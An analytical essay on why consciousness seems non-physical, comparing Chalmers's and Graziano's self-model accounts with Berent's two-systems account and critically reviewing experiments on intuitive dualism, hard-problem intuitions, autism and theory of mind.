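A visitor asks the robot how it knows that the square is there, and the robot answers that it sees the square. She then asks what its seeing consists of. The robot looks up the relation and finds no parts, because its record leaves out the numbers, edges and strengthened signals that were involved. It can only repeat that it sees the square. If she asks how it knows that it sees, it can't give a reason. Chalmers thinks that a system in this position will naturally treat its own state as something it knows directly, without inferring it.

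The camera could be faulty, so the designers might also let the robot record that it seems to see a square, whether or not one is there. The robot could then doubt that the square is there without doubting its own visual experience.

None of these answers is dualist, however. The robot lacks an account of its seeing. It might conclude that it doesn't know what its seeing is made of, conclude that its seeing isn't made of anything, or draw no conclusion. Chalmers's two objections to the self-model account are about how a system responds to this gap.

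### From a blank to a puzzle

Some people have suggested to Chalmers that self-models inevitably make a system puzzled about consciousness. He thinks this is clearly false, since people also represent their own beliefs and don't find them nearly as mysterious. The robot could give all the answers above without ever wondering about its seeing.

He replies on the account's behalf that a particular kind of self-model may produce the puzzle. He divides people's sense of being directly acquainted with their experiences into presentation, the sense that an experience is immediately there, and revelation, the sense that introspection shows the experience's full nature.

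Revelation seems the more important part for dualism. Suppose the designers add a marker to the robot's record indicating that the description is complete. If an engineer then tells the robot that its seeing consists of millions of multiplications, this conflicts with its record. Without the marker, the robot could accept the engineer's account as the missing detail.

Chalmers admits that someone still has to explain why people have this sense of acquaintance, and that his proposal is in some ways closer to a full description of what needs explaining than to an explanation. Balog, in *Disillusioned*, doubts that anyone could explain this sense without mentioning consciousness. She imagines yogis who have special concepts for some of their own brain states. Like someone noticing a pain, a yogi picks out such a state directly, while he is in it, and learns nothing about its mechanism. But the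 states aren't experiences, and the yogis admit that they have no idea what they are. Balog thinks that the yogis wouldn't be puzzled, even though a description of their self-models would match a description of ours almost exactly. If she is right, the description leaves out whatever makes people puzzled.

The yogis admit that their knowledge of these states is partial, while people tend to regard their knowledge of a pain as complete. This may be the difference Balog is looking for, and it can be described as a difference in how a system treats its own records, without mentioning consciousness. She would probably answer that this misses what people mean by revelation, which she considers an essentially phenomenal notion that people can understand only by reference to experience. A marker that labels a record as complete may well leave something out, but it seems enough to make a system resist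 a mechanical account of its states, which is much of what the self-model account has to explain.

A brain could plausibly come to treat its model as complete, because keeping track of what the model omits takes extra information that the brain may not store. *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, a short paper on Chalmers's meta-problem, instead traces our puzzlement about consciousness to one particular method that the brain uses to process sensory input. Its central claim is that agents whose brains used this method would be puzzled about consciousness even in a purely physical world.

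### Not seeming physical and seeming non-physical

The second objection generalizes the one about the headless woman. Failing to represent a state as physical is different from representing it as non-physical. Chalmers gives the example of his computer. He might have no idea how its processes work, but they don't seem non-physical to him in the way consciousness does.

The philosopher François Kammerer, whose paper *Can you believe it?* criticises Graziano's theory on other grounds, has also asked him why people don't think of consciousness as something whose weight nobody has measured yet. Kammerer's point is that the attention schema contains no information about weight, which is different from representing attention as weightless.

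Graziano replies that people regard the physical properties of consciousness as irrelevant, not unknown. He compares this to a tap on the shoulder. The brain's model of the touch includes its location, pressure and duration, but probably nothing about taste. People don't conclude that the touch is bland or has a taste they haven't discovered, because taste doesn't seem to apply to a touch. In the same way, the attention schema doesn't include weight or hardness, so those properties seem not to apply to awareness.

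This answers the question about weight, and it shows how people could deny something when asked about it simply because their model leaves it out. But it doesn't fully explain dualism. Weight is just as irrelevant to a calculation on a computer, and most people don't conclude that the calculation must be non-physical.

In Graziano's theory, the attention schema represents one physical property of attention, its rough location inside the body. It also represents attention as having the power to make a person understand and act, but no size, weight or texture. He compares the result to a ghost. Its location and power may be what distinguish it from a calculation, which people don't think of as a thing that has a location and makes decisions. On this reading, awareness seems non-physical because of both what the model includes and what it omits.

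That would also explain why the arm schema doesn't make people dualists about their arms. It leaves out the muscles and blood vessels but includes size, shape and weight, so it still represents the arm as physical. The explanation is plausible but largely untested. Graziano infers the contents of the attention schema from how people describe awareness, so those descriptions aren't independent evidence of its contents.

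### Why the illusion is so hard to give up

Most people can be persuaded that colours as we see them aren't really on the surfaces of things, but they usually find it absurd to be told that their experiences aren't really there. If introspection misrepresents inner states as vision misrepresents colours, people should be able to accept both mistakes about equally easily. Kammerer quotes John Searle's remark that "surely no sane person could deny the existence of feelings", and he argues that anyone who calls consciousness an illusion must explain why that view seems so crazy. He calls this the illusion meta-problem, and Chalmers calls it the resistance problem.

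Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, reports a partial answer from Pereboom. People can check their perception of colour by moving or using an instrument, but they can't check introspection in these ways. This explains why nobody has corrected the mistake, but not why the suggestion of a mistake seems absurd, since people are willing to be unsure about plenty of other things they can't check.

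Graziano illustrates his own answer with a girl who pretends to be a puppy. She knows she isn't one because her memories and her brain's model of her body all represent a human child. If a scientist altered all of these to fit a puppy, she would feel that she was one, even if someone pointed out that puppies don't understand English and she saw the force of the argument. People who accept a scientific theory of consciousness are in her position. The theory changes what they think when they reason about consciousness, but not the automatic model they rely on when they introspect.

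This convincingly explains why the intuition persists, but not why people resist the idea that it is mistaken. Two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them, yet nobody finds it absurd that they are equal. Kammerer concludes that neither Graziano nor Pereboom has explained this resistance. He links it to the intuition that appearance and reality are the same in the case of experience, so that if someone seems to herself to be in pain, she is in pain.

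His own solution concerns how people think of an illusion, as a state that affects them just as a correct perception would, but without the real object. Correctly perceiving an experience would involve having one, so an illusion of experience seems incoherent. Chalmers accepts that this explains some of the resistance. But people object just as strongly to the statement that nobody has conscious experiences, which doesn't mention illusions.

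The resistance problem is more serious for the claim that experience doesn't exist than for the self-model account of dualism. Many philosophers believe that pains are brain states, and few of their opponents call that insane. But people find it almost impossible to give up the belief that they have experiences, which physicalists and dualists share. An account of why experiences seem non-physical could be correct even if it didn't explain this stronger conviction. Still, the same model is supposed to produce both beliefs, so Graziano needs to explain why one is so much firmer than the other.

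### Modelling other people's awareness

Attention matters in dealing with other people too. If Anna is looking at the last piece of cake, it helps to know whether she has noticed it. Graziano proposes that people use the idea of awareness to keep track of other people's attention as well as their own. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review of the field, quotes an early statement by Graziano and Sabine Kastner that other people's awareness is computed by "the same machinery that computes information about our own awareness".

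Kelly, Webb and colleagues (2014), in *Attributing awareness to oneself and to others*, tested this claim at Graziano's laboratory in Princeton. They scanned the brains of 50 people who looked at a cartoon face called Kevin next to an object and rated how aware he was of it. Kevin looked either towards the object or away from it, and his expression either suited the object or didn't. When both cues suggested awareness, participants rated him "very aware" on 81% of trials. When the cues conflicted, they most often chose the middle rating.

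The researchers reasoned that any brain region that works out Kevin's awareness should be more active when the cues conflict. Several regions were, including the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), an area towards the back of each side of the brain that earlier studies had linked to theory of mind.

Between one and eight weeks later, 18 of the participants returned for a second experiment. They pressed a key whenever they saw a faint dot, while the researchers used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt a small area of the TPJ. In 13 people, the researchers aimed at the spot that had been most active when each person judged Kevin. The pulses affected detection differently on the two sides, as one would expect if disrupting one half of the brain made people miss dots on the opposite side (p = 0.03). In 14 people, they aimed two centimetres further forward, where judging Kevin had produced no significant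 activity, and found no such effect (p = 0.75).

The design is ingenious because each person's results in the first experiment determined the spot used in the second. But the evidence is thin. The effect was modest, the groups were small, and a significant result at one spot with a non-significant one nearby doesn't establish that the two spots differ. More importantly, people might have missed the dots because the pulses disrupted their attention, without affecting any model of it. Damage to the TPJ can cause neglect, a condition in which patients fail to notice things on one side. Kelly and colleagues conclude only that there may be "at least some partial overlap" between the mechanisms.

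Other researchers had already argued that such overlap comes partly from low-resolution imaging. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, scanned the temporo-parietal junction (TPJ) at high resolution and found separate areas for theory of mind and for redirecting attention to something unexpected. Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016), working in Graziano's group, gave people five tasks that activate the TPJ in *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*. One part of the right TPJ was active in all five, while other parts were specific to particular tasks, such as redirecting attention or attributing beliefs. Because the shared part also responds to memory tasks, it could be doing something much more general than modelling awareness.

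In another 2016 experiment, Webb and colleagues tried to separate awareness from attention by comparing conditions in which people did and didn't report awareness while attention stayed at about the same level. They linked awareness to networks that overlap the TPJ. Morales and colleagues objected that the experiment hadn't fully controlled for attention. Graziano (2018), in *The temporoparietal junction and awareness*, agreed that attention behaves differently with and without awareness, but argued that an imbalance in attention probably didn't explain the result.

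Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021) ran a more direct test in *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*. They scanned 32 people reading very short stories in which someone's attention moved to an object. In some stories the person directed their own attention, as when Kevin looked for a red tie. In others the object drew their attention, as when Kevin noticed the tie. Half the stories were about another person and half were about "you".

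The researchers trained a computer program to work out from brain activity which kind of attention a story involved. In the left TPJ it was right 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the right TPJ it did not do significantly better than chance. They then trained the program on stories about the reader and tested it on stories about other people, and vice versa. It was right 51.9% of the time, which suggests that the left TPJ handles stories about oneself and stories about others in partly similar ways.

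These differences are small, which is partly to be expected because the stories differ by only a few words. Guterstam and colleagues had predicted that the brain would represent one's own attention and another person's attention differently, and they looked for similarity only after finding no difference. Also, when the story was about "you" noticing a tie, participants were thinking about their attention in an imaginary closet, which is very different from modelling their actual attention while they looked at the screen.

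### How close this brings the two accounts

The evidence for Graziano's claim is weak, but the claim brings the self-model account closer to the two-systems account. If he's right, people, like René, use one system for both themselves and others. Both accounts would then predict some link between dualism and the ability to reason about others, so finding such a link would no longer clearly favour the two-systems account.

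Brain imaging aside, both accounts rely on separate models of minds and physical objects. A system can represent awareness as lacking weight and hardness only if it has some idea of things that have them. To think of its seeing as non-physical, the robot with the red square would need a model of physical objects to compare it with, and no way to translate between that model and its model of seeing. Jack and colleagues think people also lack a way to translate between the two.

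The accounts still differ over what makes minds seem non-physical. Berent attributes it to a clash between theory of mind and the rule that objects move only on contact, while Graziano attributes it to the content of one model, with no clash needed. Theory of mind also covers much more than attention. Someone could be good at tracking what others notice but bad at working out what they believe, and only the first ability should matter to the attention schema.

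### Whether experience is real

A self-model account doesn't by itself settle whether experience is real. Chalmers points out that a realist about consciousness can read his proposal as describing how genuine experience seems to the person who has it, while an illusionist can read it as describing the illusion.

Frankish distinguishes strong from weak illusionists. Strong illusionists hold that experiences have no qualitative feel, only physical properties that introspection misrepresents as feels. Weak illusionists hold that the feels are real but that people wrongly attribute some features to them, such as being private or impossible to describe. Both can accept that a simplified self-model makes experience seem non-physical.

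Graziano's own position has been hard to determine. Kammerer quotes him in 2016 as writing that "Consciousness doesn't happen. It's a mistaken construct." By 2024 Graziano was calling consciousness a caricature. He compared people's idea of it to a picture of a house that has been photocopied until it is black and white and badly blurred, though the house itself exists. He thinks the brain's model probably represents something real, because evolution is unlikely to have made brains spend energy modelling something that doesn't exist. In his view, that something is attention or a closely related process.

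An illusionist can go further and make a debunking argument that if someone could fully explain why people believe in consciousness without mentioning consciousness, the belief would seem to have no support. Chalmers considers such arguments the best ones for illusionism, but he isn't persuaded. Something can be part of a process even if an explanation of that process doesn't mention it. For example, a programmer can explain behaviour in terms of computations without mentioning the neurons that carry them out. Consciousness could likewise carry out the process that a self-model account describes in neutral terms.

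Balog, a physicalist and a realist about experience, thinks that a pain is a brain state and that people have two unconnected ways of thinking about it. Even a dualist could accept much of the self-model account. If a non-physical mind carried out some of the computations that produce people's judgments about themselves, its model of itself could still be simple and leave out how the mind worked.

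## Which mental states seem least physical: thoughts or sensations

An onlooker who sees Anna reach for her coffee explains the movement by what she wants and believes. If dualism comes from this kind of reasoning, as the two-systems account holds, then thoughts should seem the least physical of her mental states. If dualism comes from the brain's simplified model of its own experience, then sensations, such as seeing the red of the cup or feeling an ache in her tooth, should seem less physical than her thoughts.

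The predictions are clearest for Berent's version of the two-systems account, which concerns the clash over Anna's hand, and for Pereboom's version of the self-model account, on which introspection gives mental states simple qualities. Other versions fit the contrast between thoughts and sensations less neatly. Robbins and Jack trace dualism partly to how people think about feelings, and Graziano's attention schema represents a person grasping a thought in the same way as it represents a person grasping an apple. A result can therefore count against one version of an account without counting against the account as a whole.

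### The objection from belief

Chalmers tests explanations of why consciousness puzzles people by asking whether they would apply equally to belief. Philosophers have many questions about how a brain could believe, for example, that Canberra is in Australia, but these questions don't baffle people the way pain does. An explanation that applies equally to belief and pain therefore predicts that belief would puzzle people more than it does.

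This counts against the idea that dualism comes from concepts with no translation between them. No one can work out how to apply the concept of pain from knowing about neurons, but the same is true of the concept of belief. The robot René would use his second system for both. Chalmers thinks pains are more puzzling because they seem to have a specific quality, and a lack of connections between concepts doesn't explain why anyone would attribute that quality to them.

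The self-model account has the same problem. People who introspect on a belief find no neurons, yet the belief doesn't seem non-physical the way a pain does. Direct knowledge doesn't distinguish beliefs from sensations either. The robot with the red square couldn't say how it knew it was seeing, and a person usually can't say how she knows she believes something. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested that sensations are special because people know directly which sense they are using, such as whether they are seeing or smelling. Chalmers answers that people know just as directly whether they believe something or want it.

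Chalmers's own proposal faces the objection too. If the brain simplifies the complicated process of seeing into a single relation, it could do the same for believing. He considers several replies. Perhaps the brain can represent what beliefs do more easily, so believing doesn't end up as an unexplained relation. Or perhaps the puzzle is strongest where a simple relation joins a person to a simple quality, as in seeing red, while a belief has a complex content, such as that the cat is on the mat. The reply he finds most promising appeals to the sense of acquaintance. Someone looking at a red cup seems to be in direct contact with the red and with her experience of it, but not with what she believes.

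That describes the difference well, but the self-model account still has to explain it. The robot's designers could mark its record of seeing as complete, and they could do the same with its record of believing, so the account needs a reason why a brain would do one and not the other. One possible reason, though it is only a guess, is that beliefs rest on evidence. A woman who believes that a shop is shut may have to change her mind, so her brain has to keep track of what the belief depends on. Her toothache doesn't rest on evidence, so there may be nothing further to keep track of.

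Graziano could reply more simply that Anna isn't conscious of believing that Paris is in France while she is thinking about coffee, so her attention schema wouldn't represent her as aware of that belief. But his theory then seems to imply that the belief would seem as nonphysical as a pain once she attends to it. Some people do report a non-sensory experience of thinking, though Chalmers considers this intuition less universal and less striking than the one about sensations.

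### Thoughts seem less bodily than sensations

Chalmers assumes that people find beliefs less mysterious than sensations. Berent's results with the standard probes seem to suggest the opposite, since her participants see thoughts as less bodily than sensations, actions and emotions.

Her explanation is that people can easily link some mental states to a part of the body. Seeing goes with the eyes, walking with the legs and anger with the face, but knowing the difference between good and bad doesn't go with any visible part.

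The two-systems account seems to predict this pattern, but the explanation from body parts doesn't need theory of mind, and the lists of traits don't separate the two explanations well. Many of the thoughts, such as having a concept of a person or forming sentences, aren't states that an onlooker would use to explain why somebody moved. Anger explains a slammed door as well as any belief does, yet it is grouped with the bodily states. If dualism came from the states that people use in theory of mind to explain action, anger should seem about as disembodied as belief.

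Desires would be a better test, since they are central to theory of mind and have no obvious organ. The afterlife probe provides some evidence about them. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues found in *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs* that people in six populations judged knowledge and desires more likely to continue after death than perceptual and bodily states, although the researchers did not consider the overall pattern of answers dualist. This result fits the two-systems account better than the contrast between thoughts and emotions does, but it also fits the explanation from body parts.

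People can also call a sensation "bodily" without meaning that it is physical. A toothache seems to be in the tooth, and few people would expect it to continue without the tooth. But someone can accept this and still wonder how anything happening in a tooth or a brain could hurt.

### Mary sees a rose

In her paper on the hard problem, Berent tested people's intuitions about Mary, the colour scientist from the black-and-white room. She reasons that if people think Mary gains something because experience is not physical, then the more significant they find her first sight of a red rose, the less physical it should seem to them. She predicted the opposite, that the experience would seem significant because it seems bodily.

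In the first experiment, 25 people read about Mary and about Jack, a billiards champion who has a perfect feel for how balls move and then learns the laws of motion in a crash course. On seven-point scales, they rated how transformative each new experience was, how different Mary's or Jack's brain scan would look afterwards, and how much the scan beforehand would differ from that of a twin without the expertise. They rated Mary's first sight of colour as transformative, but not Jack's new knowledge. They also thought seeing colour was more likely to show up in Mary's brain than her scientific knowledge had been. Ratings for her knowledge averaged near the neutral midpoint, so people were unsure whether it would show up, rather than convinced that it wouldn't.

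Mary and Jack differ in many ways, so in the second experiment Berent compared Mary with Susan, a painter of red roses who learns the science of colour for the first time. Separate groups, 57 people in total, read the two stories. Readers again judged only Mary's experience to be transformative, and only hers to be clearly likely to show up in the brain. Those who found Mary's experience more transformative also thought it more likely to show up in the brain (a correlation of 0.48). There was no such relationship for Susan (−0.03).

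Perhaps people gave these answers because seeing involves the eyes, whether or not Mary is conscious of what she sees. To test this, Berent asked 29 people to compare two ways in which Mary might see her first rose. In one, a scientist flashes a picture of it too briefly for her to notice, though she afterwards recognises the word "rose" more quickly. In the other, she sees it plainly. Participants thought the conscious experience was more transformative and more likely to show up in her brain. The result was the same in a fourth experiment with 56 people.

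These experiments are good evidence that people expect conscious experience to make a difference to the brain, but weaker evidence that they think of it as physical. Descartes, a dualist, would also expect Mary's scan to change when she sees the rose, since he thought the mind acts on the body. Saying yes to the brain-scan question about a sensation is therefore compatible with both physicalism and dualism. Saying no about a thought is more revealing, because it denies even a connection between the thought and the brain. Berent acknowledges that her predictions for the rival view rely on assumptions that go beyond what Chalmers claimed. The weakest of these is probably that people who see experience as nonphysical would expect no change in the scan.

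A reviewer also objected that seeing colour for the first time may simply be a bigger or more emotional change than learning some physics. Berent replies that nobody has explained how the size of the change could make an experience seem more bodily, and that her later experiments don't compare perception with knowledge. But people might well expect a more dramatic experience to leave a bigger mark on the brain, which would produce both ratings and the correlation between them. The later experiments don't rule this out, because plainly seeing a rose is also more dramatic than a flash that Mary never notices.

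### Essentialism pulls the other way

Berent uses essentialism, the belief that living things have an innate essence that lies in their bodies, to explain why a bodily experience should seem significant. On this view, a raccoon painted to look like a skunk is still a raccoon, because paint doesn't reach its essence. In the same way, people judge whether a change has really transformed someone by asking whether it has reached the person's core. If that core is in the body, seeing can reach it, because people link seeing to the eyes, but abstract knowledge can't.

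Berent expected people to judge machines differently because people attribute essences to living things. In the fifth experiment, 28 people read about Mary, Jack and two AI systems that gained matching experiences, which Berent described without words such as "seeing". Participants found only the human perceptual experience transformative. This fits essentialism, though they may have just doubted that the AI systems experienced anything.

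In Berent's view, essentialism is one of the competing assumptions that can overpower intuitive dualism. Dualism identifies a person with an ethereal mind, while essentialism identifies a person with something in the body, so people can hold a mixed view of who they are.

The afterlife probe gave Berent some evidence for this. Participants favoured innate traits as well as thoughts. For example, they thought knowing the difference between living and non-living things was more likely to survive than knowing the difference between Paris and London. Berent thinks people expect innate traits to survive because these traits seem to reveal the person's essence. But if the essence lies in the body, as she also says, people should expect it to die with the body. She can answer that people want the person's core to survive, wherever it was, but then essentialism would fit whether people expected innate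 traits to survive or to die.

The link to dualism is also uncertain. In the fourth experiment, participants also answered the replica and afterlife probes. Those who found Mary's conscious experience more transformative were more likely to say that a replica would have the donor's sensations, actions and emotions (a correlation of 0.32). The correlation for thoughts was 0.18 and not statistically significant. With 56 participants, these correlations are too close to show that the link is specific to one kind of trait. Berent later summarised the result as showing that people with stronger dualist intuitions were more likely to find Mary's experience transformative. But a thorough physicalist would get the highest possible score on the measure with the 0.32 correlation, because they would say that the replica has all the donor's sensations, actions and emotions.

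### Zombies compared with Mary

In her 2024 paper, Berent argues that the zombie and Mary thought experiments elicit opposite intuitions about whether consciousness seems physical. The zombie case prompts people to compare consciousness with a body, and the mind seems ethereal by comparison. Mary's case prompts them to compare seeing with knowing, and seeing seems bodily by comparison. Since consciousness doesn't change between the two cases, she concludes that at least some of these intuitions come from human psychology and can't be trusted to show what consciousness is.

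Her evidence for the half of this argument about Mary comes from the 2023 experiments with 57 and 29 people, and she has no data for the half about zombies. She admits that dualism in the world and dualism in human psychology would explain the zombie intuition equally well. It's also unclear whether the intuitions conflict. Someone could expect every conscious experience to show up on a scan and still find it conceivable that a creature with the same brain had no experience.

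People's answers about zombies may instead depend on the word "zombie" itself. *Zombie Intuitions* tests this hypothesis with three corpus studies, four surveys and an experiment. When a word has several related senses, the most familiar one can keep influencing people after the context has ruled it out. People have learned from films that zombies have no inner life, which may make a philosopher's zombie easier to conceive of than it would be under another name. If so, the intuition is poor evidence for either account.

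### What people think science cannot explain

Asking whether science can explain a mental state gets closer to the hard problem than asking whether it shows up in a brain scan. In the first study of *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?* (Gottlieb and Lombrozo, 2018), 317 people rated 46 mental phenomena, from reaching for objects to falling in love, on whether science could one day fully explain each one and whether that idea made them uncomfortable. About 50 people also rated the phenomena on each of six features, such as being complex or unique to humans.

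The more a phenomenon involved a subjective feeling that only the person having it can know, the less people thought science could explain it (a correlation of −0.67 across the 46 items). Complexity made almost no difference (−0.06), so people don't seem to doubt that science can explain the mind merely because it is complicated.

The wording of that feature combined having a feel with being private, and a second study with 218 people separated them. Privacy, meaning that an outside observer can guess but never truly know, predicted doubts about science best (−0.73). Having a subjective feel also correlated with doubts (−0.64), but it was not a significant predictor once the researchers controlled for privacy and knowledge through introspection. This weakens the study as evidence of hard-problem intuitions, because the hard problem is about the feel. However, the three features were so closely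 correlated that their ranking may not be very reliable.

Participants judged depth perception and the sense of touch much easier for science to explain than feeling pride or love at first sight, according to WPSU, a public radio station. Philosophers would not expect this, since touch has a distinctive feel and so should be a good example of the hard problem. Pride and love involve feelings too, but they also matter to how people see themselves. In another of the studies, people doubted science more about abilities that they thought made humans exceptional (−0.79). Across the 46 items, people's ratings of whether science could explain a phenomenon closely tracked how comfortable they were with the idea (0.92). The ratings may therefore partly reflect which parts of the mind people are uncomfortable having science explain.

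Privacy as the main predictor still supports the self-model account, which says that people know their own states without knowing the mechanisms. It also fits Jack and colleagues' version of the two-systems account, in which information from the inside plays a large part. *Science Can Explain Other People's Minds, But Not Mine*, a master's thesis (Gouveia, 2019), reports that people doubt science more about their own minds than about other people's. If this is right, the doubts probably don't come only from reasoning about others, but people might also just think of themselves as special.

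### How many people have the hard-problem intuition

Gottlieb and Lombrozo found that people doubted science more on some phenomena than on others, but most people were fairly confident in it overall. In a later study with 92 phenomena, the average rating was 4.76 out of 7, above the midpoint. Among 299 students who had taken an average of four psychology courses, it was 4.83.

In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz asked about pain more directly. He told 58 people about research linking the feeling of pain to activity in a particular brain area, and about the chemical composition of water. 81% agreed that the brain activity fully explains pain, and 79% agreed that the feeling of pain is just that activity. Average agreement was not significantly lower than for water and H₂O. A follow-up with 64 people gave similar percentages for pain, even when some participants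 read no research beforehand, though agreement about water was higher overall.

In another study, Díaz told 60 people that the relation between pain and brain activity was controversial. Agreement fell to 47% and 57%. Some of those who disagreed said pain was something more than brain activity, but as many said the science was incomplete. In a final study with 119 people, those who had a lower opinion of the science were more likely to see a gap between pain and the brain, but those who paid more attention to their own feelings were not.

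Díaz concludes that few people have the intuition and that those who do are doubting the science, and he infers from this that there is no hard problem. The claim that few people have it is a fair challenge to Chalmers, who assumes that such intuitions are widespread. Díaz's other conclusions are less convincing. Someone who finds it absurd that pain could be brain activity has a reason to rate the research as poor, so the intuition could cause the low rating. Díaz tested this by checking whether attention to one's feelings explained the link between the two, but he measured attention with three statements such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential", which measure little of how consciousness seems to someone. People may also agree with a confident scientific statement while still feeling that it can't be right.

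Newer evidence suggests that opinion is divided on whether consciousness is physical. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) reports a survey that asked the same questions about consciousness and digestion, including whether physical processes are necessary and sufficient for them. People generally described digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness. Those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more likely to say consciousness wasn't physical, so religious belief may account for some of the variation.

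Most people may also lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness, which covers colours and pains alike. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that philosophers mostly denied that a robot could see red or feel pain, while other people denied only the pain. In *No Problem* (2019), Sytsma and Ozdemir extended this work across cultures and argue that the concept is not widespread. Chalmers replies that "see" can refer just to detecting something, which a robot can do, while "pain" more readily suggests a feeling. Either way, people treat seeing red and feeling pain differently, though both are standard examples of the hard problem, and the self-model account has to explain why pain is the stronger example.

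### One intuition or two

Emotions are the best reason to think that intuitive dualism and the hard-problem intuition are distinct. Berent's participants find emotions more bodily than thoughts, while Gottlieb and Lombrozo's participants doubt that science can fully explain pride or love. Beliefs show the opposite pattern, since they seem easy to separate from the body but don't make people wonder how a brain could produce them. If both judgments came from one sense that the mind isn't physical, the states that seem least bodily should also seem hardest to explain.

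This comparison relies on different people answering different questions. A better study would give the same people a list of beliefs, desires, emotions and sensations, and ask whether a replica would have each one and whether science could explain it. If the states came out in the same order on both questions, the case for two intuitions would be much weaker.

Berent can explain the difference without a second intuition, since she thinks dualism weakens when a question draws attention to the body. That may be why seeing colour seems more bodily than knowledge. But she explains the hard problem by saying that consciousness seems non-physical because the mind in general does, and on that view thoughts should be more puzzling than sensations. She says the standard examples are sensations because these can transform a person. This works for Mary, who undergoes a change, but it doesn't explain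 why an ordinary toothache, which transforms nobody, seems harder to explain than an ordinary belief.

If there are two intuitions, each account explains one of them better. The two-systems account can explain why people can easily imagine knowledge and desires without a body, though the fact that no body part matches them might explain this just as well. The self-model account, especially with Chalmers's sense of acquaintance, can explain why someone who knows that a toothache depends on the brain still finds it odd that it hurts. But it would then explain a puzzle that many people don't report, and it would need something more to explain belief in ghosts and the afterlife.

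Evidence for one account would then count less against the other. If people who are worse at reading others' minds also give fewer dualist answers about replicas, that would support the two-systems account of why minds seem separable from bodies, but it wouldn't show that those people are less puzzled by pain.

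## Whether dualism tracks the ability to reason about other minds

If reasoning about other minds helps make people dualists, then people who are worse at it should be less dualist. Flusberg and Tager-Flusberg (2006), in *Autism, language, and the folk psychology of souls*, drew this prediction from Jesse Bering's view that belief in an afterlife grows out of how people understand one another. Autistic people often do worse than others on tests of theory of mind, so on Bering's view they should rarely think of the dead as having mental states. Flusberg and Tager-Flusberg knew of no systematic test of this prediction. In their experience, autistic people seemed less distressed than others when a loved one died, but some said that dead people go to heaven.

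They suggested that autistic people can acquire such beliefs through language, since vocabulary and grammar are the best predictors of how well autistic children do on theory-of-mind tasks. Someone who has learned from other people that there is a heaven may still not find it natural to separate minds from bodies. So counting believers isn't a good way to test the prediction.

### Autistic and non-autistic adults

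Berent, Theodore and Valencia tested whether dualism tracks the ability to reason about other minds, using the replica and afterlife probes, in *Autism attenuates the perception of the mind-body divide* (2022). Their abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *The Idea That Mind and Body Are Separate Is Natural*, summarises four experiments. In the first, autistic people were more likely than non-autistic people to say that psychological traits would appear in a replica of the body. In the second, non-autistic people said that thoughts would persist after death, and autistic people did not. In the Los Angeles Times (2022), Berent describes the autistic participants as unsure about this, which is weaker than denying it.

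In the third experiment, autistic people were more likely to regard traits as innate. Berent reasons that people who see thoughts as part of the body will find it easier to believe that babies are born with them. In the fourth experiment, among non-autistic participants only, those who had more trouble with theory of mind gave more physicalist answers.

The autistic participants were more likely than the others to answer yes on the replica probe and less likely to on the afterlife probe, so a general habit of agreeing can't explain the difference.

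However, people can give physicalist answers and still have the dualist intuition. Berent told Nautilus that autistic people understand what others think "less intuitively, more by relying on reasoning." If they rely on reasoning here too, they may work out that copying a brain copies the thoughts, even if that feels odd. After Berent discussed the study on Twitter, one reader from the autism community was surprised that neurotypical people believe in an afterlife and called the idea fringe. His rejection of the belief doesn't show whether he ever found it intuitive. Berent and Sansiveri's speeded word-sorting task would be a good check, because it detects dualism in people who deny it and leaves them little time to reason.

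The afterlife answers may also reflect religion. Berent mentions another study in which autistic people were more often atheists. *Religiosity of adults on the autism spectrum* cites Deeley's argument that people need theory of mind to understand the symbols in myths and rituals. If he's right, a weaker theory of mind could make people less religious, and so less likely to say that anything survives death, without changing how they think about minds and bodies. This objection applies much less to the replica probe.

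### Men and women

Because autism involves far more than theory of mind, Berent next looked for a smaller difference among neurotypical people. Women do slightly better than men on many tests of theory of mind, so she predicted that men would be less dualist. The 240 people in her study of the 80 traits included equal numbers of men and women, and nobody judged the same trait on both probes.

Men and women differed in the way the two-systems account predicts. Men were more likely than women to say that traits would appear in the replica (p = 0.01), and the difference was concentrated in thoughts, with no significant difference for actions or emotions. Women judged the replica less likely to have the donor's thoughts than the other traits (p < 0.0001), while for men this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

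The other results fit less well. Men were less likely than women to say that traits would survive death, but the gap was about as large for actions and emotions as for thoughts. Women are on average more religious than men in many Western countries, which could produce this gap. In a separate sample of 242 people, men were more inclined to call traits innate, and again the difference was no larger for thoughts. Yet Berent expected a difference on the grounds that dualists think of thoughts, in particular, as too ethereal to be inborn.

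Participants in the first sample then took a test of theory of mind. They read 20 short stories and quickly judged whether a character held a certain belief. In one, Lisa last saw Jacob asleep on the beach and doesn't know that he has since gone swimming, so she falsely believes that he is asleep. In another, some girls sleep through a power cut that melts their ice cream, so they have no reason to believe that it has melted. Participants can't do well just by reporting what they know themselves, because the characters' beliefs can differ from the facts. Men were less accurate than women (p = 0.04) and slower (p = 0.05).

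Across men and women together, people who were more accurate also had higher dualism scores (r = 0.24, n = 217, p < 0.001). Accuracy on the test accounts for only about 6% of the variation in dualism scores. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.11 to 0.36, which corresponds to 1% to 13% of the variation. The true link may be stronger, because a test with only 20 questions measures ability roughly, and this tends to weaken a correlation.

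Careless answering could also produce the correlation. Someone who clicks at random gets about half the stories right and has a dualism score close to 0, because random answers don't favour thoughts over other traits. A careful participant gets most of the stories right and, if she has the usual intuition, scores above 0 on dualism. A mixture of careful and careless people would therefore show a positive correlation even if theory of mind had nothing to do with dualism. Berent excluded people with extreme answers and one person who got only 5% of the stories right, but these exclusions would not remove everyone who was guessing.

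Skill at reading could have a similar effect. A simple control would be to add stories that are just as complicated but involve no minds, such as one about an out-of-date photograph. If accuracy on those stories predicted dualism equally well, theory of mind would probably not explain the link.

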